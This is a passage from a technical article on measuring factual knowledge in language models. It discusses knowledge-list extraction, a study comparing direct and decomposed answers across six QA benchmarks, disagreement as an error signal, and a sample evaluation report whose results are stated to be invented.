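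A fact's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The GPT-4.1 list gives most marriages under only one spouse. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 of these and asked GPT-4.1 who the other spouse was married to. It named the right person 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and otherwise made something up. They take this as a sign that the model can't tell that marriage works both ways. A simpler explanation is that it couldn't recall the fact in reverse, a failure that Calderon and colleagues found to be common even for facts that a model has encoded.

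The list also changes from run to run. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini about ancient Babylon ten times. Each run produced about 1,700 names, but on average only a third of the names in a pair of runs appeared in both. Some differences were only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". Names that Wikidata covers in detail were more stable than those it lacks. The choice of model mattered far more. Llama 4 Scout produced about 440,000 names, many of them invented or off topic, before the researchers stopped it after four days.

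Hu and colleagues describe their list as a lower bound on what the model knows. Only the true statements on it can count toward that bound, and some of those may be lucky guesses. A list is most useful for finding subjects that a sample of questions missed. An evaluator can then turn some of the listed statements into probes and test them like any other fact.

### Three ways of answering 1,433 questions

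Madhwal and colleagues' study is the most direct test of what an evaluator can learn by comparing a model's answers to whole questions with its answers to their parts. The researchers started with 1,488 questions from six benchmarks and kept 1,433. Nine models gave direct, assistive and incremental answers to each question, all closed-book. Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the nine, graded the answers. It had also written some of the decompositions, which the researchers checked by hand.

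The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three models when they answered directly. The first number in brackets is the change in percentage points with assistive answering, and the second is the change with incremental answering.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 123 | 31.7 (+26.8, +29.3) | 85.4 (+1.6, +1.5) | 84.6 (+3.2, +2.4) |
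| Mintaka | 298 | 53.7 (+14.6, +18.1) | 85.6 (−0.3, −2.3) | 86.2 (+0.7, −4.0) |
| HotpotQA | 274 | 34.9 (+1.2, +1.2) | 68.1 (−0.1, −4.3) | 73.7 (−1.2, −3.0) |
| CRAG | 163 | 31.9 (+8.6, +9.2) | 64.4 (−3.1, −4.9) | 65.0 (−1.2, −3.1) |
| FRAMES | 293 | 17.4 (+11.9, +11.6) | 71.7 (+0.3, −6.8) | 72.4 (−0.3, −6.5) |
| MuSiQue | 282 | 23.0 (+2.8, +3.2) | 47.5 (+5.0, −2.0) | 53.9 (+0.4, −7.8) |

The five other open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, also gained in most comparisons, though Qwen3-8B lost 5.3 points on HotpotQA with incremental answering. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each lost accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 10. Many of these changes are tiny. GPT-5.1's 3.2-point gain on Bamboogle amounts to four questions.

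The worked examples in the assistive prompts could account for some of the assistive gains. They probably don't account for most of Qwen2.5-72B's improvement on Bamboogle, since the model improved just as much with incremental answering, whose prompts contained only instructions. GPT-5.1 reasoned before giving its direct answers, so its small gains don't show how much sub-questions would help it with thinking off.

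#### Disagreement as a sign of error

Madhwal and colleagues then used the decomposed answers to look for mistakes. If a model's direct and decomposed answers differed, they replaced the direct answer with "I don't know". They measured precision (the share of replaced answers that were wrong), recall (the share of wrong answers that were replaced) and F1, which combines the two.

On Bamboogle, rejecting GPT-5.1's answers when its direct and assistive answers disagreed caught 63% of its wrong answers, with an F1 of 0.73. Asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure caught only 37%, with an F1 of 0.47. On CRAG, asking "are you sure?" did better, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.53 for disagreement, and rejecting answers that failed either test raised the F1 to 0.75. Across three models and six benchmarks, disagreement beat "are you sure?" in 17 of 18 comparisons, though it used several times as many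 tokens.

The more important comparison is with repeating the direct question, since any second answer can reveal that the first was unstable. Madhwal and colleagues collected seven direct answers per question from each of four models and rejected an answer if too few of the seven agreed with it. With the best cutoff, this method detected Gemini-2.5-Pro's errors with an average F1 of 0.67 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.61 for disagreement between direct and assistive answers. Disagreement did better for the three open models. Decomposition may therefore add little to error detection in the strongest models, although this test included only one of them.

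### Why agreement doesn't mean knowledge

A model can give the same wrong answer both ways, so agreement doesn't prove that it knows the answer. On CRAG, GPT-5.1's assistive answers agreed with about 60% of its wrong direct answers. Agreement was still informative, since by Madhwal and colleagues' figures about 74% of the answers that agreed were right, compared with 65% of all its direct answers.

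This problem may not shrink as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly from errors that stay the same. The varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while the stable ones stayed equally common or became more common.

Madhwal and colleagues also summarize agreement with a Reliability Multiplier, which can hide such errors:

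RM = (right answers that agree) / (right answers that differ)

"Right" refers to the direct answer. Imagine a model with these results on 100 questions:

| | Answers agree | Answers differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Direct answer wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Only 50 of the 90 answers that agree are right, or 56%, compared with 60% of all answers. Rejecting an answer here because the two differ would remove only right ones. The multiplier is still 50/10, or 5, which looks like strong support for trusting agreement, because the formula leaves out the wrong answers.

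Something similar happened in the real data. GPT-5.1's multiplier for assistive answering was highest on Mintaka, at 42. But disagreement separated its right and wrong answers less well there than on any other benchmark, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Madhwal and colleagues also report that accuracy and agreement rise together across models, with correlations of up to 0.98, but this doesn't show which of a particular model's answers are right.

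#### When both answers are wrong

In about 67% of disagreements, both of a top model's answers were wrong, and Madhwal and colleagues attribute these cases to gaps in knowledge. The 67% figure is probably too high. On Bamboogle, Gemini-2.5-Pro's direct and assistive answers agreed on 91.1% of 123 questions, which leaves 11 disagreements. But the percentages reported for that benchmark are only possible with at least 20 cases, of which decomposition helped in 5 (25%) and hurt in 2 (10%), and both answers were wrong in 13 (65%).

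Gemini got 18 Bamboogle questions wrong when it answered directly, and decomposition fixed 5 of them, leaving exactly 13. So the 67% seems to include questions where the model gave the same wrong answer twice, which aren't disagreements. The same calculation for all six benchmarks suggests that both answers were wrong in about 45% of GPT-5.1's real disagreements and a little over 40% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's.

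Two wrong answers don't prove a gap in knowledge either. One example question is about the area of the most populous city in Punjab, and the reference answer is 310 km². GPT-5.1 answered 159 km² directly, but with the sub-questions it named Lahore and gave 1,772 km². Punjab is both a Pakistani province, which includes Lahore, and an Indian state, whose largest city is Ludhiana. The answers may be for different cities, or for different boundaries of the same city.

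Agreement between answers is more useful when an evaluator has no reference answers to decide what is right, because it can show which answers to check first. Liu and colleagues tested a similar approach on individual steps. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the documents and a correct decomposition, and had it answer each sub-question repeatedly. In 70% of the cases where the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was in the least consistent step. Some wrong answers were still highly consistent. *Too Consistent to Detect* notes that different models often make different stable errors, so a second model may reveal some that repeating the question can't.

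### A report for six questions

The table below shows what a small report might look like. The questions have all appeared before in some form, but the model and its results are invented. For the parts, the evaluator filled in the correct bridge entities. For the column headed "Same answer both ways", the model had thinking on and worked through the sub-questions using its own earlier answers. A real report would need far more than six questions and would also give the model's version, the date and an interval for each total.

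| Question | Times asked | Parts known, thinking off / on | Whole question right, thinking off / on | Same answer both ways | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the future wife? | 12 | 3 of 4 / 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 / 7 of 8 | Yes | Answers with thinking |
| From which station do Greyhound buses leave in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band? | 3 | 2 of 3 / 2 of 3 | 0 of 8 / 0 of 8 | Yes | Performer encoded but not recalled |
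| Who was born first, Kwok Kin Pong or Edison Chen? | 5 | 2 of 2 / 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 / 8 of 8 | Yes | Knows both dates, but needs thinking to compare them reliably |
| Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? | 40 | 1 of 2 / 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 / 8 of 8 | No | Right, but birth year not shown to be known |
| Which of the twelve countries that formed the European Union in 1993 has the northernmost capital? | 8 | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 1 of 8 / 2 of 8 | No | Knows the parts but fails the whole |
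| Why did Oasis break up? | 32 | 2 of 3 / 3 of 3 | Not graded | Not applicable | Background facts only |

The evaluator can use the number of times users asked each question to estimate how often the model will answer them correctly. With thinking on, the model usually gets three of the five graded questions right (60%), and those three account for 57 of the 68 times users asked a graded question (84%). The model also knows all the parts of three questions, but they are not the same three, and they account for only 25 of the 68 (37%). Most of the difference between 84% and 37% is due to the popular Olympics question.

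A known part is a fact the model can supply when asked in the tested wordings with that thinking setting, but the model may not use it when answering the whole question. If a part isn't known, the evaluator can conclude only that the model didn't recall it. For the performer of *Darlings*, the evaluator can also call this a recall failure, because the model passed an encoding task.

The results for the whole question show what a user can expect, but not which facts the model knows, as the Olympics question illustrates. If the model answers the parts correctly and the whole question incorrectly, as in the European Union question, that can suggest a failure to combine facts, once the evaluator has ruled out a grading error and a different reading of the question. One such case isn't enough to measure the model's compositionality gap.

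A "Yes" under "Same answer both ways" is evidence only that the answer is stable. For the Greyhound question, the model named the same wrong station whether it answered directly or through simpler questions. A "No" is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the direct answer is wrong. For the Olympics question, the direct answer was right, and the decomposed answer was wrong because the model started from the wrong birth year.

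The last column is the evaluator's explanation of the other results, and further tests could change it. For example, if the model gives Johansson's birth year when the evaluator rewords the question, that entry should change. For the Oasis question, the finding covers only the background facts, so it doesn't show whether the model's account of the breakup is right.
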